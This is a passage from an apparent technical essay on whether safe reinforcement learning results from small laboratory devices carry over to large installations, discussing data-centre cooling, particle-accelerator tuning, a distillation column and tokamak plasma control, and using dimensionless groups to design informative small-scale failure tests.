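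The safety limits specified for an established installation may be incomplete. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues note that operators often take safety constraints for granted and don't specify them, and that logs rarely contain violations an agent could learn from. In a laboratory, the experimenter writes the cost function before training starts, but in a plant an important part of it may exist only in an operator's habits, such as never opening two particular valves together.

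A large installation also can't start over, and some systems allow at most one decision per hour. Pascoa and colleagues trained their pendulum policy for 30,000 steps, which would take 50 minutes at ten steps per second but almost three and a half years at one step per hour.

The owners of a larger system usually won't let an untrained agent control it, so Dulac-Arnold and colleagues propose judging an algorithm by how well its first policy performs after training on existing logs. A laboratory should therefore test whether an agent can take over from a competent controller without making anything worse, as it would have to in a plant. This is a different problem from learning safely from scratch on the beam.

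### What large installations relied on

Learning controllers have run on a few large installations, and the published accounts describe what their designers relied on for safety.

Google's data centres are an example of learning directly on the large system. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues list data-centre cooling plants among the systems too complex to model properly. In *Data center cooling using model-predictive control* (2018), Lazic, Boutilier and colleagues describe an agent that regulated temperature and airflow on a server floor. It began with little prior knowledge and explored by making small, random changes to its controls while keeping each control within a fixed range. The agent learned a simple linear model from this data and used it to plan. After a few hours of exploration, it regulated the floor safely and more efficiently than the existing controllers.

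The fixed ranges came from experience with the server floor itself, and nothing else in this account depends on a smaller device. The physics also helped, because a large room warms slowly and leaves time to correct a mistake, whereas a beam at 25 degrees leaves only a fraction of a second.

Particle accelerators are closer to a real case of scaling up, because the method began on small machines. In *Tuning particle accelerators with safety constraints using Bayesian optimization*, Kirschner, Mutný and colleagues (2022) used a relative of SafeOpt, the method that had tuned a quadrotor's controller. They tested it on a free-electron laser and a high-intensity proton accelerator at the Paul Scherrer Institute in Switzerland. The algorithm adjusted up to 16 settings under more than 200 constraints, such as limits on particle loss from the beam. They also limited how far it could change the settings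 in one step.

The procedure carried over from the quadrotor to the accelerator was to begin with a safe setting, predict cautiously and move gradually. The safe setting, the constraints and the measurements all came from the accelerator. A clean record on the quadrotor was a reason to try the procedure, but not evidence that any particular accelerator setting was safe. The number of settings was also within the range that Schoellig and colleagues consider suitable for this type of tuning, from a few to several tens.

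In 2022, the Japanese control company Yokogawa and the chemical manufacturer JSR announced that a learned controller had run a distillation column continuously for 35 days, operating valves that experienced staff had previously adjusted by hand. Cui, Zhu and colleagues had tested the learning algorithm in 2018 on a simulated full-size vinyl acetate plant, so the move to the real column was more a change from simulation to reality than a change in scale. Thirty-five days is a long trial for a learned controller, but even if all 840 hours passed without a violation, the result would still be compatible with an average rate of one violation every 280 hours.

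The most demanding case comes from fusion research, where a tokamak uses magnetic fields to confine a plasma, a hot, electrically charged gas. In *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning* (2022), Degrave, Felici and colleagues trained a policy to control all 19 magnetic coils of TCV, a research tokamak in Switzerland. They trained it entirely in a physics simulator, where an episode ended if the plasma or the coils went outside certain limits. On the real machine, a conventional controller created the plasma and then handed control to the policy, which issued 10,000 commands per second. The policy produced a range of plasma shapes, including two separate plasmas at once.

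Like other policies trained in simulation, this one provides little evidence about safe exploration. Its record on TCV is roughly as informative about a future power-producing reactor as the small pendulum's record is about the large one. The reactor's plasma would hold far more energy than TCV's, so a loss of control that TCV survives could damage the reactor's walls.

In these accounts, the evidence for safety comes from the large system itself or from a detailed model of it. The heat-pump study took the same approach on a smaller scale, by letting the agent learn on a complete vehicle. Four cases can't establish a rule, and these are probably not typical, because companies and laboratories are more likely to publish a successful trial than one that operators had to stop.

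### What a small system can show

Small systems are most useful for showing that a method doesn't work. A theorem or paper may state that a method keeps any machine safe under certain conditions. If a beam meets those conditions and a safety violation still occurs, the general claim is false. A run without violations supports the claim only for similar beams.

A failure on a small system needs an explanation before anyone concludes that a larger machine would fail too. Suppose a safety filter takes 30 milliseconds to compute an action. That is too slow for a small pendulum that needs a decision every 10 milliseconds, but fast enough for a large one that needs a decision every 40. Violations caused by this delay would occur only on the small pendulum, while violations caused by ignoring momentum would occur on both.

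A small device also tests the parts of a system that don't depend on size. A swapped sign, a mix-up between degrees and radians, or a watchdog that doesn't restart will cause the same trouble on a crane as on a beam. Finding such a mistake on the beam takes an afternoon. Tests on the beam can also show that messages arrive in order and that the program handles late ones, but not how long the calculation will take for a machine with seven joints.

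The experimenter can learn most by deliberately making the small system fail, changing one dimensionless group at a time until the first violation occurs. Suppose she adds delay to the small pendulum's commands, and its controller stays within its limits for delays of up to 30 milliseconds. This is a dimensionless delay of 0.19, which is 30 milliseconds divided by the pendulum's time unit of 0.16 seconds. If everything else matches, the large pendulum should tolerate up to 120 milliseconds. She can then measure the delay on the large machine without running any learning algorithm there. If its hydraulic valves take 150 milliseconds to respond, she can predict a violation from the small pendulum's results.

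An engineer can also adjust the small machine to match the large one. If she knows that the large machine has a delay of 100 milliseconds, she can add delay to the small one until the total is 25 milliseconds. She can limit the small motor's torque in software, as Pascoa and colleagues did, and add weights until the ratio matches. Matching the groups makes a small test far more informative than using whatever values the device happens to have, but she needs knowledge of the large machine to identify which groups matter.

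Repeating the test for friction, sensor noise and motor strength shows which assumption has the least room for error, and therefore which property of the large machine to measure most carefully. The experimenter should also vary these properties together, starting from the values she expects on the large machine, because mild difficulties can combine to make a learner fail, as Dulac-Arnold and colleagues found. For example, a controller that tolerates 30 milliseconds of delay with a strong motor may tolerate only 15 with a weak one.
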